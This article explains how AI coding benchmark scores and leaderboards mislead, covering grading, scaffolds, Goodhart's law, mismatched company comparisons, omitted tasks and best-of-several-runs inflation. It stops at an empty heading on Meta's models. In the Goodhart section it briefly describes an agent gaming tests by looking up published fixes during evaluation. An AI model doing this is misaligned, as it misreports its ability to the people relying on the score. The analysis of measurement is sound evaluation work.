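# How benchmark scores and leaderboards mislead when AI coding systems are ranked

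## How a coding score is made and why a ranking can fail

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. A developer runs an AI system on the tasks, a program called the grader checks each result, and the share of tasks solved is the system's score. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by that score. The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering), which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023. Its tasks come from real repairs to open-source software.

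An AI coding system that scores 75% on a benchmark is sometimes, but not always, a better programmer than one that scores 72%. To tell when it isn't, we need to know how the two scores were produced, which is easiest to explain starting with a single task.

### One task, from issue to verdict

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes an issue from Django, a Python framework for building websites, along with its fix. Someone reported that Django's login code queried the database even when there was no username to look up. The two-line fix makes the code return immediately if the username or password is missing.

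Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned 2,294 episodes of this kind into test items. They collected about 93,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the relevant tests on each candidate before and after the human fix, and dropped it if the software would not install or if no test went from failing to passing.

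Each surviving pull request has two parts. The code change is the reference patch, or gold patch. The changes to the test files supply the hidden tests, which the system under test never sees. The system receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. It must return a patch, which is a file listing the lines to add and remove.

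The grader restores the old codebase, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the system's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the grader tries to fix its formatting, and if that fails, the task scores zero. Otherwise, the score depends on two lists of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they represent the problem reported in the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, and they catch patches that fix one thing but break another. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Every test on both lists must pass for the task to receive any credit, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure.

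The grader never compares the system's patch with the reference patch. Jimenez and colleagues intended this, since a good engineer might repair the login code in another way and should get credit for it. It also means that "solved" only means "passed these tests". A clumsy patch that passes gets the same score as an elegant one, and a correct patch that fails an overly specific test gets no credit.

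### Whose score is it?

The resulting percentage depends on the setup as well as the model, though people usually attribute it to the model alone. In the original experiments, the models of 2023 could not search a codebase for themselves, so Jimenez and colleagues had to choose which files to show them. With the same tasks and grader, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks when a standard keyword search picked the files, 4.8% when the researchers supplied exactly the files that the human fix had edited, and 5.9% when they also cut those files down to the code around the edited lines.

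Current systems find the files on their own using a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, prompts, memory and retries. Many sources call it a harness. Typically, the model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model submits a patch. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found large differences. One gives the model no tools to call, while another gives it 37 kinds of action. Some follow a fixed sequence of steps, and the most elaborate explores a branching tree of candidate repairs. Together, the agents use seven strategies for handling conversations that grow too long for the model to read. Rombaut chose not to rank the agents by benchmark score because such a score mixes the effects of the scaffold with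 those of the model, the prompts and incidental settings like cost caps and step limits.

A score also depends on the model's effort setting and the number of attempts allowed. Many recent models have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts, and the same model can behave very differently at high and low effort. An attempt is one complete run at a task. Because models are partly random, a second attempt may succeed where an earlier one failed. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved with a single attempt each. Some tables also give pass@4, the share solved at least once in four attempts. If a system has a chance $p$ of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A system with a 50% chance on every task would score 50% on pass@1 and about 94% on pass@4, while a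 system that always solves one half of the tasks and never the other half would score 50% on both.

The leaderboard of a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, gives a reasonably complete description of how its scores are made. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes its results, every current entry uses the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and each model has a separate entry for each effort level. Each entry goes through the full set of tasks four times, and pass@1 is the share of all those attempts that pass. Running out of time or room for text counts as a failure, but errors by the company hosting the model are excluded from the count. Someone else could reasonably have made different choices about these failures and errors and published different numbers for the same models. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular "setup", which means everything besides the model that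 affects the score, including the machine and whether the system has internet access.

### The benchmarks

Nearly all the evidence on how coding rankings fail comes from a few benchmarks. Several of these are splits, meaning named parts or variants of a larger benchmark.

- SWE-bench is the original set of 2,294 tasks, all in Python. Django alone accounts for 850 of them.
- SWE-bench Lite is a selection of 300 of those tasks. Jimenez and colleagues chose them to be more self-contained, so that testing would be cheaper and less discouraging for early systems.
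- SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, also from the original set. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three of them to each task, filtered out those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests, and released the result in August 2024.
- SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages, among them Java, Go and Rust. The list in *SWE-Replay* (2026) does not include Python.
- SWE-Bench Pro aims at longer, harder jobs. Of the 1,865 tasks described in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), 731 are public, and most published scores refer to these. Another 276 come from the private code of startups, and its makers hold back 858 to check later whether systems have come to fit the public ones too closely.
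- Terminal-Bench tests work at the command line, such as compiling code, configuring a server or training a model. It has 89 hand-made tasks, each with its own test suite, and a reference scaffold, Terminus 2, as described in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).
- DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in five languages across 91 open-source projects. People wrote the tasks from scratch, and *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes that the reference solutions never entered the public projects, which makes it less likely that a model met them in training. The graders are hand-written too, and check what the software does rather than how the code achieves it.

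Because the benchmarks differ in size, a leaderboard lead of two percentage points is ten tasks on Verified but fewer than two on Terminal-Bench.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known explanation of why a good measure goes bad comes from central banking. In 1971 the British authorities changed how they managed the money supply, and the economist Charles Goodhart reviewed the results in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984). Central banks had targeted the measures of money that had tracked incomes most reliably, and Goodhart later recalled that the relationship seemed to break down worst for those measures. That experience led to what became Goodhart's law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on it "for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes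 from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities.

This slogan is too blunt to be of much use, because it doesn't specify how the measure fails, and different failures need different remedies. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. Each involves a goal, here programming skill, and a metric that stands in for it, here the benchmark score.

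Regressional Goodhart is the mildest and, they argue, the one that nobody can avoid. The metric equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest metric picks noise along with skill. Suppose a developer tests twenty variants of a model on 500 tasks, and every variant has exactly a 75% chance on every task. The best of the twenty will score about 78.6% on average, purely by luck. (Real variants would spread less, since any given model solves some tasks nearly always and others almost never.)

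Extremal Goodhart occurs when a metric reaches a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. When models solved a third of Verified, a higher score mostly meant they were fixing more bugs. Near the top, the remaining tasks include some like the one OpenAI describes, where the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the issue never mentions. A further point may therefore come from a lucky guess or memorization.

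In causal Goodhart, someone changes something that correlated with the goal, and the change breaks the correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example: if informative answers tend to be long, a system that learns to write at length produces longer answers but not better ones. The coding equivalent would be a developer who notices that strong models know Django well and trains a model heavily on Django. The SWE-bench tasks that come from Django, more than a third of the total, might get easier, with little benefit to people who don't use Django. Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, works the same way even when nobody intends it.

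Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. A developer whose sales depend on the ranking may tune a system to the benchmark in ways that no customer would pay for. The system itself can also be that party. An agent trained to make tests pass may use run-time lookup, which means searching the internet or the project's history for the published fix during evaluation instead of working out a solution.

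Manheim and Garrabrant note that these failures often occur together, and on a real leaderboard they are hard to tell apart from the score alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional kind as the easiest to correct, because one can discount for it. If true skill varies between systems with a standard deviation of 4 points, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and both follow a normal curve, then the best estimate of a system's skill keeps 16/(16+4), or 80%, of its score's distance from the average. A system that scores 10 points above the average is probably about 8 points above it in skill. There is no correction this simple for the extremal kind, where behaviour changes abruptly past a point that nobody has yet observed.

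### Three faults, and two ways to be wrong

Goodhart's law covers only part of what goes wrong with coding rankings. It helps to keep three faults apart.

The simplest way a ranking can fail is by comparing scores from different test conditions, which can happen even when nobody has optimized for the benchmark. In the 2023 results on the full SWE-bench, with keyword search, Claude 2 scored 1.97% and GPT-4-turbo 1.31%. On SWE-bench Lite, Claude 2 scored 3.00% and GPT-4-turbo 2.67%, a difference of one task. Claude 2 leads on both, but a table that lists GPT-4-turbo's Lite score and Claude 2's full score under the heading "SWE-bench" would put GPT-4-turbo ahead, 2.67% to 1.97%. Differences in scaffold, effort or number of attempts can also reverse a ranking.

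Selective publication is harder to spot because every published number may be true. A developer runs several variants or several benchmarks and announces only the flattering results, which is a form of regressional Goodhart.

The remaining fault is drift, in which the score stops reflecting the skill it is meant to measure. The extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms all produce drift. It can occur even when every leaderboard entry has the same setup and every result is public. Rerunning the systems under equal conditions would expose a comparison between different setups, but detecting drift requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

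Any of the three can make scores inaccurate or put systems in the wrong order, and writing about benchmarks often conflates these problems. Suppose one system deserves 70% and another 67%. If contamination adds eight points to each, the table shows 78 and 75, so both scores are badly inflated but the ranking is right. If it adds three points to the better system and eight to the weaker one, the table shows 73 and 75, and the ranking is wrong even though the total inflation is smaller (eleven points instead of sixteen). Evidence that scores are too high therefore does not by itself show that the order has changed. The order reverses only when the errors favor the weaker system by more than the true gap between the two.

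In the early SWE-bench results, a change of setup left the top model in place but reversed the order of two others. When Jimenez and colleagues replaced keyword search with the exact files to edit, Claude 2's score more than doubled, and it still led the models tested both ways. With keyword search, GPT-4-turbo had scored 1.31%, ahead of the 0.70% scored by SWE-Llama 13b, a model the researchers had trained themselves. With the exact files, SWE-Llama reached 3.97% and GPT-4 only 1.74%. This is probably because SWE-Llama's training examples had also paired each issue with the relevant files. The comparison is imperfect because the GPT-4 entries have slightly different labels and the later figure comes from a random quarter of the tasks. Still, the pattern to look for is a change of setup that helps every model but helps some much more than others.

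Ordinary noise does fairly little harm to rankings. If every system's score carries the same amount, the discount described above shrinks all the gaps in proportion, and the best guess at the order is still the order in the table. Lopsided errors do more harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a metric that equals the goal plus an error, and varies the shape of the error's distribution. If the error follows a normal curve, the harm is slight. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that most errors are small but a few are enormous, and that tail is thicker than the goal's, then the correlation between score and true value turns negative among the very highest scorers. The theorem does not apply directly to leaderboards, because percentages are bounded, but a similar problem could arise. If most scores are accurate to within a point or two and a few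 systems have found a way to look up the answers, those few will tend to collect at the top, which is the part of the table that people read.

### Who acts on the rankings

The evidence that buyers follow coding leaderboards is thin. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) states that external benchmark scores have become a routine input to choosing a model, citing a survey of 100 chief information officers. That survey appears to be *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It reports that companies increasingly consult external benchmarks, but as an initial filter, with internal tests and developers' feedback still critical. One executive it quotes says that "you still need to assess yourself". The survey doesn't give the number of respondents who use benchmarks,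 and the only benchmark it names is LM Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer, rather than a coding benchmark. Andreessen Horowitz is also an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes. The survey supports only the modest claim that large buyers look at public rankings before they run their own trials, and doesn't show how much a place on SWE-bench is worth.

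The developers' own use is much better documented. OpenAI describes Verified as having become a standard metric in the launches of leading models, and Ganhotra observes that OpenAI and Anthropic both put it beside their other headline numbers. (OpenAI has since withdrawn its support for Verified and then for Pro.) Rank matters most in a launch, because the company usually claims to be ahead of a rival. OpenAI reports that the best score on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in roughly the six months before February 2026. That six-point gain was spread across all the launches of the period, so an error of two or three points in one company's favour could decide which company led.

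Safety decisions depend on how high a score is, and hardly at all on which company is ahead. OpenAI says that tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it watches for capabilities that could cause severe harm, though it does not tie any particular SWE-bench Verified score to a safeguard. For this purpose, a score that is too low may be a worse mistake than one that is too high. OpenAI built Verified because it worried that flawed tests and vague descriptions in the original SWE-bench could make models look less capable than they were.

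## Published comparisons between scores that were not alike

Comparing scores from different conditions is the easiest of the three faults to document, because developers usually disclose the differences in a footnote or an appendix. Working out whether a difference matters is harder. Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough, but other cases require running the systems again.

### Devin and the random quarter (2024)

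In March 2024 the startup Cognition announced Devin, a coding agent. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of SWE-bench issues, "far exceeding the previous state-of-the-art of 1.96%". Claude 2 had scored that 1.96% when given files found by keyword search. Wu also quoted its score of 4.80% when given the exact files to edit.

The tests of Devin and Claude 2 differed in two important ways. Cognition ran Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 of its 2,294 tasks, and Devin solved 79. Claude 2 had received a selection of files and written a patch in one attempt, while Devin had the whole codebase, could run code and tests, and had up to 45 minutes per task.

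Testing Devin on only a quarter of the tasks matters little here. Cognition drew them at random, so by ordinary sampling theory Devin's score on the full set should be within about two and a half points of 13.86%, far above 4.80%.

The other difference, that Claude 2 could not run a test and fix its first mistake, has no such bound. Cognition found that 72% of Devin's successes took more than ten minutes, and suggested that the ability to iterate had helped. These numbers don't show how much of the nine-point gap came from that ability and how much from a better model. The comparison is decent evidence that Devin, as a complete product, fixed more bugs than the earlier systems had, but it is almost no evidence about the model inside.

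In its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days after Devin's launch, Cognition acknowledged that neither older figure was "strictly comparable" to an agent's, and gave that as its reason for charting the stronger ones. It also reported that Devin passed 23% of 100 sampled tasks when it could see the final tests, and warned against comparing that result with other SWE-bench scores.

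In a profile of Cognition, Contrary Research left out the caveats and described Devin's 13.9% as "far outperforming GPT-4's 1.7% and Claude 2's 4.8%". The 1.7% matches GPT-4's score on a quarter of the tasks when it was given the exact files to edit. Claude 2 was also given the right files, but its score covers the full set of tasks. Devin, an agent, was scored on a sample without that help, so correcting for the difference in help would widen its lead.

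Mixing up the splits can mislead readers even more. LayerLens' *GPT-5 (high) on SWE-bench Lite (SWE-agent)* gives GPT-5 at high effort 51.7% on the Lite split, while OpenAI reports 74.9% for the same model on Verified. If both scores are labeled only "SWE-bench", the 23-point gap can look like a difference between models. The lower score on Lite is surprising, since Lite is meant to contain easier tasks. Verified leaves out many unfair tasks, which may explain part of the gap, but the scaffolds may also differ.

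### The missing 23 tasks (2025)

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), published on 5 August, reports 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) followed two days later with 74.9% for GPT-5 and called it state of the art. GPT-5 appears to lead by 0.4 points, or two tasks in 500.

But OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 tasks. It left out 23 whose solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", and listed them by name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the 477 as a fixed subset that the company uses for every SWE-bench run. Even before GPT-5 came out, Anthropic had noted that its own scores for the Claude 4 family cover all 500 problems, while OpenAI's cover 477.

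How far could this move the result? 74.9% of 477 is about 357.3 tasks. (The fraction probably comes from averaging several runs, since no whole number of tasks out of 477 rounds to 74.9%.) At worst GPT-5 would have failed all 23 missing tasks, and at best it would have solved them all, so its score on the full 500 lies between

$$\frac{357.3}{500} \approx 71.5\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{357.3 + 23}{500} \approx 76.1\%.$$

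Opus 4.1's 74.5% falls inside that range. To draw level, GPT-5 would need to solve about 15 of the 23.

If the missing tasks are no harder than the rest, it would solve about 17 and keep its lead. There is some reason to expect this, because OpenAI dropped the tasks when solutions failed on its machines, a technical fault that has little to do with difficulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the same problem with 16 tasks, typically because a test needs network access or because an old version of a project clashes with the software it depends on. Epoch AI measured the effect of leaving these tasks out using GPT-5 Mini's results from a public leaderboard that covers all 500 tasks, and the score went from 59.9% to 59.8%. In theory the effect could reach 3.2 points, but at least one run on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16, so Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller.

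The omission probably changed GPT-5's score very little, but its lead over Opus 4.1 was also small. If GPT-5 solved 15 of the missing tasks instead of 17, the lead would be gone, and the published figures can't rule that out. With OpenAI's list, someone who had Anthropic's task-by-task results could answer the question by counting Opus 4.1's successes on the same 477 tasks, where its score must lie between 73.3% and 78.1%.

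Anthropic and OpenAI also used different setups. Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and turned extended thinking off. OpenAI ran GPT-5 at high effort with a short prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI says the same prompt did not help o3, its previous model, so the best prompt can differ between models.

The same arithmetic can also support a ranking. Maginative's *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 4.1* put Opus 4.1 ahead of o3. OpenAI reported 69.1% for o3, again on 477 tasks. If o3 had solved all 23 missing tasks, it would have scored only 70.5% on the full set, still four points below Opus 4.1. The omitted tasks therefore could not change the order, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

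Anthropic also left out tasks. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet as state of the art on SWE-bench Verified, and Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* records that the model's 63.7% came from 489 of the 500 tasks. On all 500, the score would be between 62.3% and 64.5%. Anthropic also published 70.3% for the same model, from a setup that used more computing power to run parallel attempts and ranked the results. That score was 6.6 points higher, a difference three times as large as the 2.2-point uncertainty from the 11 missing tasks. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic used all 500 tasks in later releases.

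Both companies disclosed their omissions, but later publications repeated the figures without those disclosures. Local AI Master's *GPT-5 for Coding 2025* states that GPT-5 resolved "374 out of 500 real production bugs", which is evidently 74.9% multiplied by 500. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* has the same problem, because the starting figure matches GPT-5's score on 477 tasks. If the 80.9% came from all 500, the true gain was between 4.8 and 9.4 points.

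By early 2026, tables compiled from several sources had become a problem of their own. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* lists Anthropic's 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Verified, or 82.0% with parallel computing, along with 69.8% for the same model from Vals AI, an independent tester with a standardized scaffold. GPT-5.2 appears with 75.4%, a Vals AI figure. A reader who takes the developer's number for Sonnet 4.5 and the tester's for GPT-5.2 will put Sonnet ahead by 1.8 points. With Vals AI's numbers for both, GPT-5.2 leads by 5.6. (That assumes Vals AI did not change its setup between the two runs.)

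Leaving 23 tasks out of a score was tolerable in 2025, but it would make a ranking of the top models unreliable now. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows the top three models in September 2026 at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, all on the same scaffold. Four tasks separate first place from third, so leaving out 23 could hide any order among the three.

### Two companies, two sets of scores (June 2026)

When a score leaves out some tasks, readers can at least calculate a worst case, but they usually can't do so when two companies publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists the figures OpenAI published with its GPT-5.6 models alongside those in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

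| Model | OpenAI's figure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.0 | about 81 to 83 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.3 | 88.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 82.7 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each rank their own model first, with a score of 88.0. OpenAI's figures put GPT-5.5 ahead of Mythos 5 by 3.7 points, while Anthropic's put it behind by five to seven. Both sets of figures rank the three Claude models in the same order, so only the comparison between companies is unreliable, and a buyer choosing between the companies cares about that comparison.

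Anthropic's figures come from the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, except for the lower GPT-5.5 number, which is a reproduction from an outside leaderboard. In all four rows, the developer reported a higher score for its own model than its rival did. This could be because companies know best how to run their own models or because they tune their setups to the test, and the table is not enough to tell which.

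Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained network, but Fable 5 refused on safety grounds in 20.9% of Anthropic's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those trials instead. Fable 5's score is therefore a good measure of what a customer would get, but a poor measure of the network itself. The highest score in R&D World's chart, 91.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, is also hard to attribute to the network alone, because Ultra is a mode in which the model directs a team of subagents. Sol scored 88.8 without the team.

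### Four launches in a week (September 2026)

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI launched models within a few days of each other, and each published a score on DeepSWE. The scores were 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They did not come from a single experiment. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, observed that anyone relying only on the published benchmarks might conclude that Meta now had the best model for agentic coding and that Fable 5.1 was far behind.

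Meta ran Muse Spark itself but, according to Marie's account of its methodology, took its rivals' scores from Datacurve's public DeepSWE leaderboard. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* gives Muse Spark 75.4%, Anthropic's Opus 5 74.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 73.0%. Meta's lead over Opus 5 is therefore 1.4 points, less than two tasks out of 113. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) pointed out that Datacurve's leaderboard had no entry for Meta's score as of 4 September.

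The 75.4% also came from a setting that customers could not yet buy. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) said that this "max" reasoning mode would be released after further safety testing. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the setting below it 61 on a general index of ability, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Fable 5.1's 66. Meta's comparison with its own previous model also used different reasoning settings. Muse Spark 1.3 appears to gain 20 points over Muse Spark 1.2, which scored 55.0% on DeepSWE, but Meta ran the old model at "xhigh" and the new one at "max".

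Google took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from the same leaderboard. Vellum's copy of Google's table lists Opus 5 at 74.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7%. Meta lists Sol at 73.0%. The leaderboard may have changed between the times the two companies copied it, or they may have copied different entries. The discrepancy is only 0.3 points, but that is also the gap between first and second place in Google's table.

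OpenAI's table also seems to contain other companies' numbers. In the row for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Marie found the same four comparison scores that Anthropic had published (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3), followed by Google's 19.1 for Gemini. OpenAI's DeepSWE score for Fable 5.1 matches the 67.4% in Anthropic's report. Marie takes this as strong evidence that OpenAI imported the values, and the matches are hard to explain otherwise.

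Fable 5.1's 67.4% is 6.6 points below Datacurve's figure for Opus 5, a model Anthropic had already released. The new model may be worse, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 scores 167 on Epoch AI's index of software engineering benchmarks and GPT-6 Astra scores 164, the reverse of their order on DeepSWE. The index measures something broader, so it doesn't show that the DeepSWE order is wrong, but it does make a difference in setup a plausible explanation.

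The largest discrepancy of that week was on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, not coding. Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark's revision, scaffold, tools, budgets or scoring, since gaps this large are unlikely to come from the models alone. Opus 5 beats Sol in both tables, but comparing scores across the tables can mislead. Muse Spark 1.3 scores 49.6% in Meta's table, 0.7 points below Opus 5, but would appear 22.7 points ahead if compared with Anthropic's figure for Opus 5.

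Changing the scoring rule can change the ranking without new test runs. Meta gives two scores for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, one with partial credit for unfinished tasks and one without. Opus 5 leads Muse Spark 68.3 to 66.9 with partial credit but trails it 31.4 to 32.0 without. Anthropic and Google both published a score of 75.4 for Opus 5 on the same benchmark, but Google took the number from Anthropic's announcement.

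### When the benchmark itself changes

Benchmarks also have versions, and people often drop the version number. Google and Meta labelled their DeepSWE rows "v1.1", but the four launch scores circulated as "DeepSWE", so readers could not tell whether a result was from version 1.0 or 1.1.

Terminal-Bench scores can differ widely between versions. In the same week, Meta's table had three models between 86 and 89 on version 2.1, while the five comparison scores that Marie traced in OpenAI's table ranged from 19 to 56 on version 4.0. Readers are unlikely to mistake 88 on one version for progress over 52 on another because the numbers are so far apart. A smaller revision is more likely to mislead them because the old and new scores both look plausible.

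The test software changes too, even when the tasks stay the same. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits it uses for Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI retested key models, gave its setup a new version number, and removed the older results from its default chart. If it had added new models to the old chart, they would have looked better than their predecessors because of the new setup. OpenAI had a similar problem with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It explained in a footnote to the GPT-5 launch that some scores differed slightly from those in an earlier post because the exam had changed.

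### Why developers quote each other

Some of these comparisons may be dishonest, but a company that wants to compare its model with a rival's has no perfect option. If it runs the rival's model itself, it may run it badly. The lower scores that Anthropic and OpenAI published for each other's models are consistent with this. The company can instead quote the rival's own number, which the rival can't complain about.

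Google mostly quotes competitors' published scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* says that results for other companies' models are those companies' own reported numbers unless otherwise noted, at the maximum reasoning setting where one is available. Google DeepMind ran those models itself only when it could find neither a reported score nor an official leaderboard. This favors competitors in one respect, because they appear at their best published setting. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) does better still by linking to a version of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard filtered to a single scaffold, Terminus 2.

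Marie accepts the argument for quoting scores, provided that the company names its source and the test protocol is the same. The objection is to unequal treatment, where the new model may get a fresh test, the newest scaffold and a search for the best configuration, while its rivals appear with older or lower-effort results. Readers then mistake the table for a head-to-head experiment. I find this diagnosis hard to fault, though only the companies know how often the new model gets special treatment.

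Even when one company runs every model itself, it may not test them under the same conditions. Meta's *Muse Spark eval methodology*, which covers an earlier model, describes an image test in which Meta's own model and Gemini had a cropping tool while GPT had a Python interpreter. There may have been a good reason for this, since models train with different tools and forcing one to use another's can also be unfair.

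If even a correct solution fails a task on the developer's machines, the task can't measure the model's ability, and counting it as a failure would penalize the model for a problem with those machines. OpenAI left such tasks out and published a list of them, which is defensible. It is a mistake, however, to rank models by comparing the resulting score with a score out of all 500 tasks.

### What has to match

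Before taking the difference between two scores as a difference between two models, one would want to know that the following were the same:

- **The tasks**, including the split, the version and the list of exclusions. The number of tasks is not enough, because two developers might each drop 20 and drop different ones.
- **The scoring rule**, including what happens to time-outs, refusals and machine errors.
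- **The scaffold, prompt and tools**, along with the machine and its network access. Controlled experiments have measured some of these effects separately.
- **Effort and limits** on time, tokens and cost.
- **The number of attempts**, and whether the score is an average or the result of picking a winner.

It also matters whether each score came from a model alone, a model with a fallback, a team of subagents, or a mode not yet on sale.

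Whether systems should be tested under identical conditions depends on what is being compared. To find out which model is better at driving a given scaffold, everything except the model should stay fixed, as on DeepSWE's leaderboard. Someone deciding which product to buy needs to see each one run in its own best setup, with the same tasks and scoring and comparable budgets. SWE-bench keeps two boards for this reason. The main Verified leaderboard accepts all sorts of systems, from simple loops to ones that make several attempts and review them, and a separate "bash only" board compares the models. Comparisons become misleading when a table mixes the two kinds of score.

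A mismatched comparison can still be useful if the gap between the systems is larger than the mismatch could explain. The 23 missing tasks could explain GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.1, but not Opus 4.1's lead over o3. When the scaffolds differ or a version is unknown, there is usually no way to put a limit on the effect, so a lead of a point or two is very weak evidence that one system is better.

This evidence consists of individual cases that came to light because someone noticed a discrepancy or a developer disclosed enough to reveal one. The cases establish that leading companies have repeatedly and openly published comparisons between scores that were not alike. They can't show how common the practice is, because they aren't a random sample of published comparisons. They could overstate it, since properly matched comparisons attract no articles. They could also understate it, since a developer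 who leaves out 23 tasks without mentioning it will not appear in a collection like this one.

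## What developers publish and what they leave out

Before a launch, a company can choose which of its own test results to publish. It can therefore leave out an entire score, which is a much larger omission than leaving 23 tasks out of one.

### Why the best of several honest scores is too high

Suppose a developer runs one model on the same benchmark several times. The model's long-run average is $\mu$, and luck moves single runs around it with a standard deviation of $s$, following a normal curve. With two runs, the higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average of the two is, on expectation, just $\mu$, so half the gap is inflation. The gap has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, and a normal variable centred on zero has an average size of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

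$$E[\text{best of 2}] = \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot s\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} = \mu + \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu + 0.56s.$$

For more runs, the calculation starts from the fact that the best of $k$ falls below some level only if all $k$ do. If one run has probability $\Phi(z)$ of landing below $\mu + zs$, the best of $k$ has probability $\Phi(z)^k$. Averaging over that distribution (with $\varphi$ for the normal density) gives

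$$E[\text{best of }k] = \mu + s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz.$$

The integral is about 1.16 for five runs, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. It grows slowly, so most of the benefit comes from the first few runs.

Suppose a model's true score is 75% on a benchmark where $s$ is one point. If its developer runs it ten times and publishes the best result, the published score will be about 76.5% on average. A rival tests its own model once, and that model's true score is 75.5%. The weaker model would score higher about 36% of the time if each developer ran one test, but publishing the best of ten runs raises that to about 81%.

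If someone then tests the weaker model again, the score will probably drop, because the run the developer picked was the best partly by luck. Each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new run has only a one in eleven chance of beating the other ten. On average, it will score 75%.

Developers usually choose between variants that differ slightly in skill, so picking the highest scorer does some good. Suppose the true skill of ten variants has a standard deviation of one point, and luck adds noise of the same size. Their scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the best score is about 2.2 points above the average. Half of that lead reflects skill, so the developer has found a variant about 1.1 points better than average but published a score that makes it look 2.2 points better.

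Averaging avoids the problem because the mean of ten runs has no upward bias, and its noise is about a third of $s$. Anthropic states in the footnotes to its April 2026 launch of Claude Opus 4.7 that the model's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score is an average over five attempts per task.

### Meta's 27 private models

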